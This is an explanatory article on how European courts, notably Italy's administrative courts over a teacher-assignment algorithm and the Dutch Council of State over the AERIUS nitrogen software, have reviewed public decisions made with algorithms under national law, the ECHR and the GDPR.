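# How European courts reviewed algorithmic decisions by public administrations

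## How European courts review decisions made with algorithms

Public administrations across Europe use software to calculate taxes, award benefits, allocate university places and choose whom to inspect. People can usually challenge the outcomes in court, where judges apply law that legislators mostly wrote with human officials in mind. Since 2017, courts in several countries have had to decide what that law requires when software sends a teacher to a distant school, calculates the nitrogen from a farm, marks a household as a fraud risk or refuses a discount on an electricity bill. No single code governs such cases, so judges draw on national administrative law, the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

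In *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, describes an algorithm as a finite, unambiguous series of steps that produces a result from inputs. This includes a spreadsheet that calculates a benefit from fixed criteria. The ombudsman says public bodies should take particular care when using algorithms because the software applies laws and decrees, and because people who depend on a public service mostly cannot go elsewhere.

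### What a judge checks

Courts usually review a public body's administrative decisions, which are binding acts that settle a person's rights or duties, such as a refusal of housing benefit, a tax assessment or a residence permit. An official's note that a file looks odd is not a decision, because it changes nobody's legal position. Much public-sector software produces something closer to that note, such as a flag, a ranking or a suggested amount. The court then reviews the decision that followed and considers the software as part of how the body reached it. If the only result was a closer look at the file, the person may be unable to bring an ordinary challenge, and would then have to rely on data protection law or argue that the scrutiny itself breached a fundamental right.

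If a town stops a family's housing benefit because its software put their income above the limit, their lawyer can question the town's competence, meaning whether the law gave this body, and the official in whose name the letter was sent, the power to decide. The answer is not obvious if no official looked at the file. The decision also needs a legal basis, meaning a rule in force that lets the town stop the benefit and, if the software pulled in tax or employment records, a rule that allows that too. A judge can also set aside a decision that rests on a wrong figure. For example, the software may have counted a one-off payment as monthly income.

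The town has a duty to give reasons, which means stating the facts and rules on which it based its decision. The family needs those reasons to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and the court needs them to review the decision. A fair hearing normally means that the family could comment before the town acted. National law allows exceptions, some of them old. Germany's administrative procedure act lets authorities skip the hearing where the circumstances do not call for one, and gives decisions issued with automatic equipment as an example.

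A measure that limits a right is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and fairly balanced against its aim. Stopping the whole benefit over an excess of five euros might be disproportionate. Equal treatment requires the town to treat like cases alike. A rule that looks neutral can still breach this requirement if it disadvantages one group, such as part-time workers, more than others without good reason.

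Judges review a decision more closely when the statute leaves the official less freedom. If the statute fixes the amount, the judge can recalculate it. If the official may weigh the circumstances, the judge normally intervenes only when the result falls outside what a reasonable authority could decide. Software complicates this distinction because whoever writes "minus 20 points after a year without work" into a program exercises the official's discretion once for everybody. Whether a programmer had the authority to do so is again a question of competence.

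When a claim succeeds, the court usually annuls the decision, and the public body must decide again within the limits the court has set. Claimants generally have one month to challenge a decision in Germany, six weeks in the Netherlands and two months in France, so a person who learns a year later that software produced a figure in the decision may be too late to challenge it.

### Three kinds of software

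Rule-based algorithms apply rules written by people and give the same output for the same input. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes benefit systems of this kind, which run on "if–then" rules: if a person's income is below a threshold, then they qualify. A judge who has access to such a program can compare it with the statute line by line. The errors to look for are mistakes in translating the statute into code and false data.

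A risk score is a numerical estimate, based on past data, of how likely a person is to do or be something. A tax office that can audit only a few returns may score all of them and audit those with the highest scores. If the scoring works as intended, a score of 0.2 means that about 20 in every 100 people with records like the taxpayer's turned out to owe tax. She cannot refute the score by proving her honesty, because it describes people with similar records rather than her alone. She can challenge the choice of factors, the quality of the past data, or the weight the office gave the score.

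Self-learning systems derive or change their own criteria from data, without a person writing each rule. French tax officials use such software to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. Developers supplied images, and the software extracted a pattern for recognising pools. According to press reports, it sometimes identified solar panels as pools. The Défenseur des droits warns that even the designers of learning systems lose the ability to understand the logic of the results.

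In a passage that Biber reproduces, the advisory division of the Dutch Council of State reasoned that an official who relies on such a system does not understand why it links one fact to another, and so cannot properly justify the decision. The division also called the term "self-learning" "confusing and misleading" because an algorithm does not understand reality. The term does little harm if it means only that no person wrote the criteria.

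These labels overlap. "Risk score" describes an output and "self-learning" describes how a program arrives at its criteria. A self-learning program can produce a risk score, but so can a short formula with weights that a statistician estimated once and published. It also matters to a court whether the criteria keep changing after launch. The public body can rerun the case in front of the judge if the developers freeze the model, but if the model keeps updating, the version used for the decision may no longer exist unless somebody kept a copy.

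### The legal texts

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only in accordance with the law, for one of the aims listed in the article, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. One of those aims is the economic well-being of the country, which governments invoke to justify hunting for welfare fraud. To decide whether an interference is in accordance with the law, judges ask whether it has a basis in statute, whether people could foresee how the authority would use its power, and whether there were safeguards against arbitrary use. Collecting and linking personal data can itself count as interference, so a person can rely on Article 8 before the authority has made any decision.

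The EU Charter adds two procedural rights. Article 41, on good administration, includes the right to be heard before an adverse measure, access to one's own file, and the administration's duty to give reasons. It addresses the EU's own institutions, but the EU Court (the Court of Justice of the European Union) treats good administration as a general principle that national authorities must also respect when they apply EU law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. Equality of arms, the principle that neither side may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case, comes from Article 47 and from the Convention's fair trial article. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. Because the GDPR is EU law, the Charter will often apply when a public office processes personal data with software.

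Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. If an official clicks "approve" on every result, a court has to ask whether the decision was "solely" automated or had meaningful human involvement, meaning review by a person with the authority, information and time to depart from the software's output. The EU Court's *Schufa* case on credit scoring concerned how far the article also covers a score that one organisation computes and another acts on.

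Under the three exceptions in Article 22(2), an automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Public bodies mostly rely on legal authorisation, since they seldom decide under a contract and consent is doubtful when the other party is the state. Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention, a chance to put one's view and a way to contest the decision, but only under the contract and consent exceptions. Where a statute authorises the automation, the safeguards are whatever that statute provides, and a court can ask only whether they are suitable. Sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, may be used in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

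Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to learn, on request, whether automated decision-making exists and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. A marked-up text of the regulation published by the law firm Osborne Clarke also sets out provisions that strengthen or limit this right. Articles 13 and 14 require the body to provide the same information without being asked, but the Article 14 duty does not apply where a law with appropriate protections expressly provides for obtaining the data, as it may when a benefits office draws on tax records. Article 23 lets legislators restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22 for aims that include taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and preserves the essence of the right.

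The GDPR protects only living people and their personal data, so a company disputing a permit usually cannot invoke it. A separate directive covers police use of personal data. National law sometimes applies more broadly. According to the Défenseur des droits, French obligations from 2016 apply whenever an administration uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision, even if the software processes no personal data.

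The wording of Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. In Osborne Clarke's markup of the draft, the article would list the conditions under which a decision may rest solely on automated processing, instead of opening with a right. The contract exception would apply even where a human could have made the decision, and the exception for decisions authorised by law would remain. The EU's data protection authorities objected that the text should still read as a prohibition with exceptions, as Cuatrecasas reports in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026).

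Member state governments may not have wanted the change either. An early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop it, according to the digital rights network EDRi (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A month later, a coalition that included the French human rights league was still appealing to legislators (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Courts therefore continue to apply the 2016 text. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed them until 2 December 2027 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

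### Which court does what

Most disputes start and end in national administrative courts. The highest of these is a supreme administrative court, which in France and Italy is called the Council of State. In the Netherlands, the Council of State has a similar role for permits, while tax cases go to the Supreme Court. Constitutional courts, where they exist, decide whether the statute behind a decision is valid. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they may test it against treaties, so the European Convention on Human Rights carries unusual weight in the Netherlands.

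The EU Court in Luxembourg rarely hears a case brought directly by the person concerned. Any national judge who is unsure what a provision of EU law means can pause the case and send the Court questions, and a court of last instance generally must. The EU Court interprets the provision in a preliminary ruling, and the national judge then decides the dispute. The interpretation also binds other national courts that apply the same provision, so a ruling about a private credit agency can determine a benefits office's obligations to a claimant.

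The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom. A person can apply only after exhausting the remedies in their own country, and within four months of the final national decision. The court rules on whether the state violated the Convention and can award money, but it cannot annul a benefit decision or switch off a program. National judges also apply the Convention, so many of the important Article 8 rulings on government software come from them.

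### Five questions about contestability

A right to go to court is of little use to someone who does not know what to argue. A decision is contestable in practice when the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Can the person learn that the public body used software? This step fails quietly. The Défenseur des droits had received few complaints about algorithms by 2024, and explained that people contest the result of a decision more than the process, because its automated character is not directly visible.

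2. Can the person learn the rule? Simple software can still be secret. The Swedish town of Trelleborg used rule-based software for social assistance and argued, when the journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the code, that it was a trade secret. An administrative court of appeal held that the code was a public document, as Biber recounts. With a self-learning system the code may reveal little, and a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the result would have changed had the person's data been different, may be more use.

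3. Can the person see the data? A perfectly sound rule gives a wrong answer if a register lists a former partner as still living at the address. Article 15 of the GDPR gives access to the personal data, and Article 16 a right to have errors corrected.

4. Can a judge check the result? The judge needs the same material as the public body, enough technical help to understand it, and the power to look behind the output. Equality of arms is at stake here, all the more when the vendor holds the code and the public body itself cannot explain it.

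5. Can the person obtain a remedy? Annulment of one decision helps one claimant and leaves the software running. A ruling against the statute or regulation behind the software can stop it for everybody, though it may come years later and pay nothing to the people whose benefits the system had already cut.

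## Italy: the algorithm that assigned teachers to schools

In July 2015 the Italian parliament passed Law 107, a school reform the government promoted as the "good school". The law authorised the education ministry to hire teachers in bulk on permanent contracts and provided for a national round of transfers the following year. The ministry used software for both. Many teachers challenged their assignments in court, and because no Italian statute regulated decisions by algorithm, the judges had to work out the rules themselves.

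### What the software did

The recruitment plan ran in phases. After an ordinary round of hiring, phase B filled posts still vacant in the schools' regular staffing. Phase C filled additional posts, meant for extra teaching and for covering absences of up to ten days. Teachers made one application for both phases. They ranked all the provinces of Italy and, if qualified for support posts, which serve pupils with disabilities, stated a preference between those and ordinary posts. The statute required the ministry to go through each teacher's provinces in order of preference and, within each province, to consider the types of post in the teacher's chosen order.

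In the summer of 2015, 71,000 teachers applied, and 9,000 of them had an offer by the early hours of 2 September, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Scuola, algoritmo segreto per spostare insegnanti precari*, which relayed a report in the daily Il Messaggero. About 7,000 of the 9,000 would have to move to another region, mostly from the south to the north. The software matched each teacher's score against up to 100 provinces in the teacher's order of preference. Teachers without a match went where schools needed them.

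The 2016 transfers followed a collective agreement and ministerial order no. 241 of 2016, which divided teachers into phases A to D. The ministry commissioned the program from HPE Services, which led a consortium with Finmeccanica. The program worked in three steps: preparing the input data, assigning areas and schools, and publishing the results. Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, classify it as an if/then expert system, so it followed set rules and did not learn from data. It took the current rules, competition results and vacant posts as input and produced lists of assignments and transfers.

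Such a program can still produce results that look absurd. Suppose three teachers live in Bari, and each lists Bari first, then Rome, then Milan. In September the ministry has one post in Rome and one in Milan. In November it releases a post in Bari.

| Teacher | Score | September (phase B) | November (phase C) | If the ministry had filled all three posts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | Rome | already placed | Bari |
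| Bruno | 80 | Milan | already placed | Rome |
| Carla | 70 | no post left | Bari | Milan |

The software takes Anna first, finds nothing in Bari and gives her Rome. Bruno gets Milan. Both now have permanent jobs and leave the ranking, so when the Bari post appears, Carla is at the top of the list. Carla, who has the lowest score, gets it and stays at home, while Anna and Bruno move. This happens without any programming error, because posts are released in phases, as the statute provided, and earlier assignments are not reopened. But Anna sees only her own letter, which would have been the same if the software had dropped a preference or a score had been mistyped.

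### Access to the source code

The first breakthrough came after Gilda, a teachers' union, asked the ministry in 2016 for the algorithm behind the transfers between provinces. On 15 September the ministry handed over a memorandum by HPE Services that described the program in Italian. The union's lawyer put on record that the memorandum was a summary and left out conditions in the collective agreement. The ministry then refused to release the source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. It argued that the code was not an "administrative document" under Law 241 of 1990, Italy's general statute on administrative procedure, and that intellectual property law protected it.

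In ruling no. 3769, TAR Lazio (2017), the regional administrative court in Rome, found for the union. The program alone determined each teacher's post, so the whole procedure, from gathering the data to the final act, took place inside it. The judges therefore concluded that, for the purposes of access, the software was an administrative act in electronic form. A private company had written it, but the ministry had commissioned it, held it and used it for a public task. Few people can read code, but a teacher can hire someone who can. The judges accepted that the memorandum let an ordinary citizen follow the program's logic, but it was still one party's own account, and only the code would show whether the programmers had made errors. Copyright protects the author's economic interests, which the union would not harm by copying the code to defend its members. The union could use the code for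 that purpose only.

The ruling did not make the software public. Marongiu (2023), in *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships*, notes that only people with a direct, concrete and current interest have a right of access, and that copyright and trade secrets still prevent everyone else from seeing the software. In 2020 the same court upheld that right for candidates for posts as school managers, who complained that the exam software had failed to save their answers. The court rejected the developer's objection that disclosure would destroy the program's market value, according to MediaLaws' *Recent Italian administrative courts' decisions about algorithms and their relevance*. Spain's Supreme Court later ruled similarly on the code behind electricity discounts.

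Gilda gave the transfer code to four engineers, whom it described as experts from two universities in Rome. Molise Tabloid published the union's summary of their report. The programmers had written phase A in COBOL, which dates from around 1960, and phases B to D in C. The engineers found the code redundant and confused for such a simple task, and thought that several people had altered it over the years. Lines were missing from the listing. The ministry had not supplied the database structure, the technical specifications or the files to which the code referred, and the engineers could not tell whether the ministry or the company had prepared the input data. They concluded that a full check was impossible.

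The union commissioned this report, and clumsy code does not prove that any particular teacher got the wrong post. The gaps matter more, because the Lazio court had assumed that the source code would give complete knowledge of the program. Four engineers who had the code could not reconstruct the transfers, since the outcome also depended on the data and how they had been prepared.

### Whether software may replace the official

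Teachers who wanted to challenge the transfers themselves had to go to ordinary labour judges, because Italy has brought most public employment under private law and administrative courts hear disputes over recruitment but not transfers. According to Mancosu's *Le contentieux des actes pris sur la base d'algorithmes*, labour judges often found for the teachers but could only order the ministry to correct one transfer at a time. When teachers challenged the ministerial order that had imposed the software, the Lazio court declined to hear the case (no. 2512 of February 2017).

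Italy's Council of State reversed that position in a series of identical rulings between October 2017 and March 2018. It treated the choice to use the software as an act by which the ministry organised itself, and the software as part of that act, so administrative judges could review it. The Council also considered this fairer, because an administrative court that annuls a general act annuls it for everyone, whereas case-by-case correction helps only those who sue.

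The cases went back to the Lazio court, which ruled for the teachers in a long series of judgments starting in September 2018. In judgment no. 9230/2018, it gave two grounds. The first was that support teachers could not avoid a rule that tied them to the same type of post for five years, although Law 107 had waived a comparable three-year restriction for other teachers. The second was that the ministry had left the whole operation to an unknown algorithm, even though computers may only assist an administrative procedure.

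In *sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), TAR Lazio again ruled for the teachers and restated the second ground in its strictest form. It held that the ministry had carried out no real administrative activity, because an impersonal program had run the whole procedure. A program could never secure the guarantees of an administrative procedure, such as the right to take part and to receive reasons, however carefully its designers allowed for individual circumstances. Without reasons, neither the teacher nor the judge can follow how the ministry reached its result, which weakens the constitutional right to defend oneself in court.

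The Council of State issued the first of its 2019 rulings seven weeks before this judgment, so the lower court was maintaining a prohibition that the higher court had already abandoned. MediaLaws nevertheless presents the 2019 rulings as a U-turn from this judgment.

### The algorithm as a legal rule

The claimants in that earlier case were upper-secondary teachers from the Bari rankings, hired in phase B. The ministry had offered them lower-secondary posts in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. Weeks later, in phase C, lower-ranked colleagues got local posts in their own subjects. The Lazio court rejected the claim in December 2016. In August 2017 the Council of State ordered the ministry, as an interim measure, to look again for suitable local posts "beyond" any automatic computer process. The ministry did so, and by the 2018/19 school year the claimants were teaching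 in upper-secondary schools.

The final judgment, Consiglio di Stato's *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), opens by praising automation. The judges did not object to software that leads directly to the final decision when a procedure handles masses of applications, relies on verifiable facts and leaves no room for discretion. They reasoned that it saves time and rules out negligence or misconduct by officials. They even called the absence of human intervention in such sorting a duty that follows from the constitutional principle of good administration.

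The judges then held that the technical rule in an algorithm remains a general administrative rule, which people make and the machine only applies. It has full legal force even in mathematical form, and like any other administrative rule it must be public, reasonable and proportionate. Because a computer has no discretion, the rule must also contain a definite solution for every possible case, however improbable. Officials may exercise discretion only when they design the tool, and they must keep testing and updating it afterwards.

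The court required knowability (*conoscibilità*), which it called a reinforced form of transparency. The administration must disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. It must also explain the legal rule behind the technical formula in terms that citizens and judges can understand. These duties go further than the 2017 access ruling, which gave the union the code and left it to hire experts.

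The other consequence was full judicial review, which means a judge must be able to examine the software as thoroughly as a decision by an official. This includes how the software was built, what data were entered, whether those data were valid and how the administration handled them. The judge must also be able to assess whether the rule is logical and reasonable.

The teachers won on two grounds. The court held that the procedure was unlawful simply because nobody could understand how the software had distributed the posts. The results also looked irrational and seemed to conflict with the statutory requirement to follow each applicant's preferences. The claimants kept their corrected posts, and the ministry had to pay 6,000 euros in costs.

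The judges never established what in the program had caused the postings. In the invented example, a complete explanation would have shown Anna that she missed out on Bari because of the order of the phases, but she would still have needed an argument against that order. The court hinted at one when it described phases B and C as a single procedure, with one application and one official starting date, but did not develop it. It ruled against the software because it was opaque, and left the fairness of its rule largely undecided.

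### Knowability, human involvement and non-discrimination

Eight months later the same section of the court heard the ministry's appeal against ruling no. 9230/2018. The teachers in this case had entered in phase C, and the 2016 transfers had sent them far away even though posts were free in provinces they had requested. The ministry argued that the algorithm was merely a mathematical transcription of its own directives. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) rejected the appeal but replaced much of the Lazio court's reasoning. The judges did not endorse that court's references to Orwell, and they held that not every detail of Law 241, which predates the digital revolution, applied to algorithmic procedures.

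They took three principles from EU law instead. Knowability entitles everyone to know when an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic in a form they can understand. Non-exclusivity means that a decision with significant effects may not rest on the algorithm alone, and a human must be able to check, validate or reject the output. Non-discrimination requires the administration to correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects, even when the algorithm is transparent and is not the only basis of the decision.

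The court added that the decision must remain attributable to the public body with the power to make it, and that this body must be able to verify the decision's logic and legality. It also rejected the software companies' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies a tool for exercising public authority accepts the transparency this requires.

The ministry lost because it had assumed that whatever the software did was lawful, when it should have proved this and explained it in technical terms, starting with the program's instructions and how it operated. Unlike the teachers in no. 2270, these claimants had not proved individual breaches of the law, so the judgment rests on the lack of transparency and, for support teachers, on unequal treatment. Each side paid its own costs because the questions were new. Ruling no. 881 of February 2020 restated the three principles.

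The court's use of EU law was looser than it appears. The transfers took place in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, so the court borrowed principles from the regulation without enforcing it. The non-exclusivity principle also omits the exception in Article 22 for decisions authorised by statute. Mancosu observed in 2019 that Italy, unlike France, had not used that option. The principle of non-discrimination did not affect the result, since nobody had alleged that the software disadvantaged a protected group.

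The Consiglio di Stato also came to describe the software differently. In April it had called the software an administrative act, but in December it called it an organisational module, a tool within the procedure. If the software is an act, claimants can ask a court to annul it for everybody, whereas if it is a tool, they must challenge the decisions it helped to produce. Judges have not drawn this consequence explicitly, and Marongiu still treats the software as a legal act.

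The burden of proof has also helped teachers outside the administrative courts. A judge in Bari upheld a phase C teacher's claim because the ministry had not shown that the software applied lawful and understandable criteria, in a ruling published in La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023). The ministry has had more success defending the transfer rules themselves. According to UniD Professional's *Procedura mobilità docenti*, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and labour cases, held that the constitution does not require the ministry to allocate posts by score alone. The source is a commercial site that gives no case number. If its account is right, Anna could insist on an explanation but would not necessarily be entitled to a post in Bari.

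### Discretion and systems that learn

The Council of State developed its doctrine in cases about software that sorted people by score and preference, but in no. 8472 it refused to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It reasoned that every exercise of public power involves some checking of facts, and that technical assessments in particular could benefit from automation. No. 2270 mentions deep learning as a case in which the administration must test and update the algorithm with special care.

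The extension works reasonably well for discretion exercised through written rules. If a ministry decides that caring for a disabled parent is worth six points, it has made a policy choice, and a court can review whether six is reasonable. The demand for a definite solution to every case is more difficult, because officials have discretion partly so that they can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw, which a fixed table of points cannot do. Galetta and Pinotti therefore consider if/then systems suitable only for simple, routine tasks, and expect any real support for discretionary decisions to come from machine learning.

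The algorithm counted as a legal rule because people had written it and the machine only applied it, a premise that fails for self-learning systems. Marongiu argues that conventional code lays down how to act, while the code of a learning system lays down how to learn to act. The resulting criteria are hard to attribute to anybody's intention, so he doubts that the software is a legal act. Like the advisory division of the Dutch Council of State, he objects that an official could not give reasons for its output. Italy's Council of State made a related distinction in no. 7891/2021, a dispute over a tender for pacemakers. It defined an algorithm as a finite sequence of clear instructions, which may run automatically, and reserved "artificial intelligence" for systems that develop new criteria from data. The lower court had conflated the two.

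Courts can still review learning systems. The duty to prove and explain applies whoever wrote the rule, and under no. 8472 an administration that cannot explain its software loses, whatever the reason. Much of what knowability covers also exists for a learning system, including its authors, its development and the data they selected. Mancosu, drawing on work by the French researchers Danièle Bourcier and Primavera De Filippi, would extend transparency to the data a system learns from. But such disclosure explains how the developers made the system without giving the teacher the legal rule applied to her, which the court said in 2019 she should have.

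One phrase in no. 8472 could also weaken the duty to explain. The ministry had to explain the program's operations "if and in so far as" they could be reconstructed, because they depended on human action before, during or after the process. A ministry using a neural network might argue that it owes no explanation because the network's operations cannot be reconstructed. The better reading is that it still owes one, since the same judgment treats the impossibility of understanding as a defect in itself. No Italian court has had to choose between these readings in a case about a learning system that assigned posts.

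### Human review of mass decisions

The two 2019 judgments are hard to reconcile on human involvement. In April the court held that sorting had to be done without human intervention. In December it again encouraged software that leads directly to a final decision, but a few paragraphs later it required a human who could reject the output.

If an official spent ten minutes checking each of the 71,000 applications of 2015, the work would take nearly 12,000 hours, equal to about 150 people working full time for two weeks. A ministry could manage that, but the check would find very little. An official who opened Anna's file in September would see the right score, the right preferences and no vacancy in Bari, and would approve Rome. Her complaint arises from a comparison with Carla in November. A reviewer also cannot simply overrule the software, because moving Anna to Bari would displace someone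 else whose file is also in order.

Human involvement can do more at other stages. Officials can test the rule on invented applicants before launch, as the ministry's team reportedly did with simulations in 2015, compare results across phases, and correct errors when a teacher complains. Mancosu proposes that the administration consult the people affected while it designs the software, publish the code and documentation, and appoint an official who understands the program and can deal with unusual cases. This fits the court's requirement that somebody be able to check and reject the output, provided that the official can change a placement. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico* likewise accepts that software may award points when fixed conditions are met. Whether review at those stages satisfies Article 22 is a separate question, and the EU Court has since read "decision"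 broadly in its *Schufa* ruling on credit scores.

### What the legislature added

Parliament was slow to act. In 2020 it amended Law 241 to require administrations to work by computerised means, but the provision, Article 3-bis, does not mention algorithms. Galetta and Pinotti read it as a sufficient basis for automating steps within a procedure, but not for automating the final decision.

Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code (Legislative Decree 36/2023) encourages contracting authorities to automate their procedures and writes the Council of State's three principles into law: knowability and comprehensibility; human involvement that can check, validate or reject the automated decision; and non-discrimination. Authorities that buy such software must ensure they have access to its source code and documentation. The engineers who examined the teacher transfer program would have needed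 much the same material. The article applies only to public contracts, so a teacher cannot use it to challenge a posting.

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 on artificial intelligence covers the whole public administration. Under Article 14, the people concerned must be able to know how an AI system works, and the administration must keep its use traceable. AI may only support official decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (2026) goes further and derives from the case law a general rule that a human official must always adopt the final measure. That is hard to reconcile with judgment no. 2270, in which the court welcomed the absence of human intervention in simple sorting.

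The new law also has a gap, since it probably does not cover the teacher software that led to the litigation. It takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not at programs that only execute rules written by people. A ministry that uses conventional code therefore remains subject mainly to the judge-made principles of 2019, while one that uses machine learning must also comply with the statute.

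### Supply teachers

The dispute over ranking and preference arose again with temporary teachers. About one in five of Italy's 907,929 teachers had a short-term contract in 2020/21, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system*. In 2020 the ministry created provincial rankings for temporary teachers, which a computerised procedure compiles. That year's order still allowed candidates to accept a post in person, but Order no. 112 of 2022 fully computerised appointments.

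Applicants now list the schools they would accept before they know which posts will be free, and the software assigns posts in several rounds as vacancies arise. According to AlgorithmWatch, the trouble arose because the software treats a teacher as having dropped out if no school on her list has a vacancy when her turn comes, and moves on down the ranking. If a school on her list has a vacancy the following week, the post goes to someone with a lower score. This is the same problem Anna had, except that this teacher may be left without a job.

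In 2023 the Lazio court declined to rule on the merits of a teacher's challenge to the algorithm (no. 8384/2023). The judges held that the ministry was acting as an employer, so the software was an act of private law and her claim belonged before a labour judge. Marongiu notes the odd result that two sets of courts may examine the same program, depending on whether a claimant attacks the system as a whole or asserts her own right to a post.

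Labour courts then disagreed about whether the procedure was lawful. The tribunal in Turin and the Court of Appeal in Catanzaro found it unlawful. The tribunals in Venice and Asti and the appeal courts in Rome and Messina accepted it as a reasonable way to fill posts quickly. The Court of Appeal in Naples held that the ministry had misread its own order by treating a teacher who had not listed a school as if she had refused a job. In *L'assegnazione degli incarichi nelle graduatorie provinciali per le supplenze*, Navilli (2025) agrees with the ministry that the algorithm was consistent with the order.

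The Court of Appeal in L'Aquila leaned the same way in a case from the province of Chieti. Posts that a teacher had requested became free in the next turn and went to applicants with lower scores. The first judge ruled for her, but the school year was over, so she received damages based on the career points she would have earned. In October 2025 the appeal court asked the Court of Cassation whether the order excluded such teachers from later turns and, if so, whether that was reasonable (Rivista Labor, 2026).

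In ruling no. 18156 of 5 June 2026, Corte di Cassazione (2026) read the waiver in the order literally, so a teacher who does not list a school gives up only that school. The judges called this clear and reasonable because it stops a teacher who got nothing from later claiming a post she never asked for. This reading does not support treating her as having given up the schools she did list. The court relied entirely on the wording of the order. By then everybody knew the rule, and the parties were disputing its meaning and fairness.

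By that time the ministry had already changed its approach. In *Parere CSPI del 12 dicembre 2025* (2025), its advisory council, the Consiglio Superiore della Pubblica Istruzione, welcomed a draft order that lets teachers who get no post in their turn take part in later turns. The council said this would remedy the unfair treatment of teachers who had not listed every school. The union UIL Scuola's guide *GPS 2026 28 FAQ* (2026) explains that, under the rules for 2026 to 2028, the ministry reassigns vacated posts by going through the ranking again rather than starting from the last person appointed, and that teachers who still have no post take priority.

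## The Netherlands: nitrogen permits and property values computed by software

Unlike Italian judges, Dutch judges hardly raised the question of whether software may replace an official, because public bodies in the Netherlands had long since automated most tax decisions, according to *Van black box naar glass box* (2023), an Erasmus University report for a local tax office. Dutch courts instead asked whether a person who disputes the software's result faces the authority on equal terms. The Council of State (Raad van State) did so in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a case about nitrogen from farms, and the Supreme Court followed in 2018 in a case about the taxable value of a house.

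### How AERIUS sorted projects

Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on heaths and bogs and damages plants that need poor soil. When the case began, 118 of the 162 Dutch sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected nature areas, were receiving too much nitrogen. Under Article 6(3) of the EU's Habitats Directive, an authority may approve a project that could significantly affect such a site only once it is certain that the project will not harm the site. Nitrogen travels far, so a permit application for one barn could require calculations for several sites, and permits stalled.

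From 1 July 2015 the government replaced most of this work with a single nationwide assessment, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS). The PAS forecast how far cleaner barns and vehicles would reduce nitrogen deposition, and let new projects use up part of that reduction. For example, extra measures on barns, manure and feed were expected to cut ammonia emissions by 6.4 kilotons a year, and the government made half of that available for new projects.

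Applicants and provinces had to calculate nitrogen deposition with AERIUS, a software package on a public website. In its Calculator module, the user enters the sources of emission, such as a barn and its animals. One poultry farm in the 2017 case kept 50,000 birds and emitted 12,500 kg of ammonia a year. A dispersion model then estimates how much of the emission comes down at fixed points in each protected site. AERIUS gives the result in moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, and one mole weighs 14 grams.

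A project that caused nitrogen deposition of 0.05 mol or less needed neither a permit nor a notification. Between 0.05 and 1 mol, a notification was generally enough. Above 1 mol, the owner needed a permit. If deposition would rise above the level in an earlier permit, or above the highest actual level of 2012 to 2014, the province also had to allocate some of the "development space" left at the site. It recorded these allocations in a second module, Register. A third module, Monitor, forecast the total deposition for every hectare.

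AERIUS is a rule-based algorithm. A provincial official still issued the permits, so the Council of State described the decisions as partly automated. AERIUS was used in many such decisions, and by the end of 2016, eighteen months after the PAS began, the authorities had received 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications.

### What the objectors could not check

Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, a foundation whose volunteers help conserve the Peel bogs in the south of the country, appealed against permits for six farms. One of them, a new dairy and pig farm in Deurne, would add up to 2.99 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year to a bog in a region where deposition was already well above 1,000 mol. The province had allowed the farm because the national nitrogen programme (PAS) predicted that total deposition would fall, so the foundation had to challenge that prediction.

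The code of AERIUS was already open source, and 190 factsheets on the website explained the results. In its ruling of 17 May 2017, the Raad van State nevertheless found that the programme could look like a "black box" to objectors. If objectors cannot see which choices, data and assumptions went into it, they cannot check how the authority reached its decision or whether the protected site is safe. Because the authority can, the parties are then in an unequal position before the judge.

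To prevent this, the court ordered the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and of their own accord, in a form that third parties can use. Objectors must be able to assess the material, or have an expert do so, and give reasons for disputing it, and the judge must be able to use it to review the decision. The duty fell on the ministers who had designed the programme, although the province had granted the permits.

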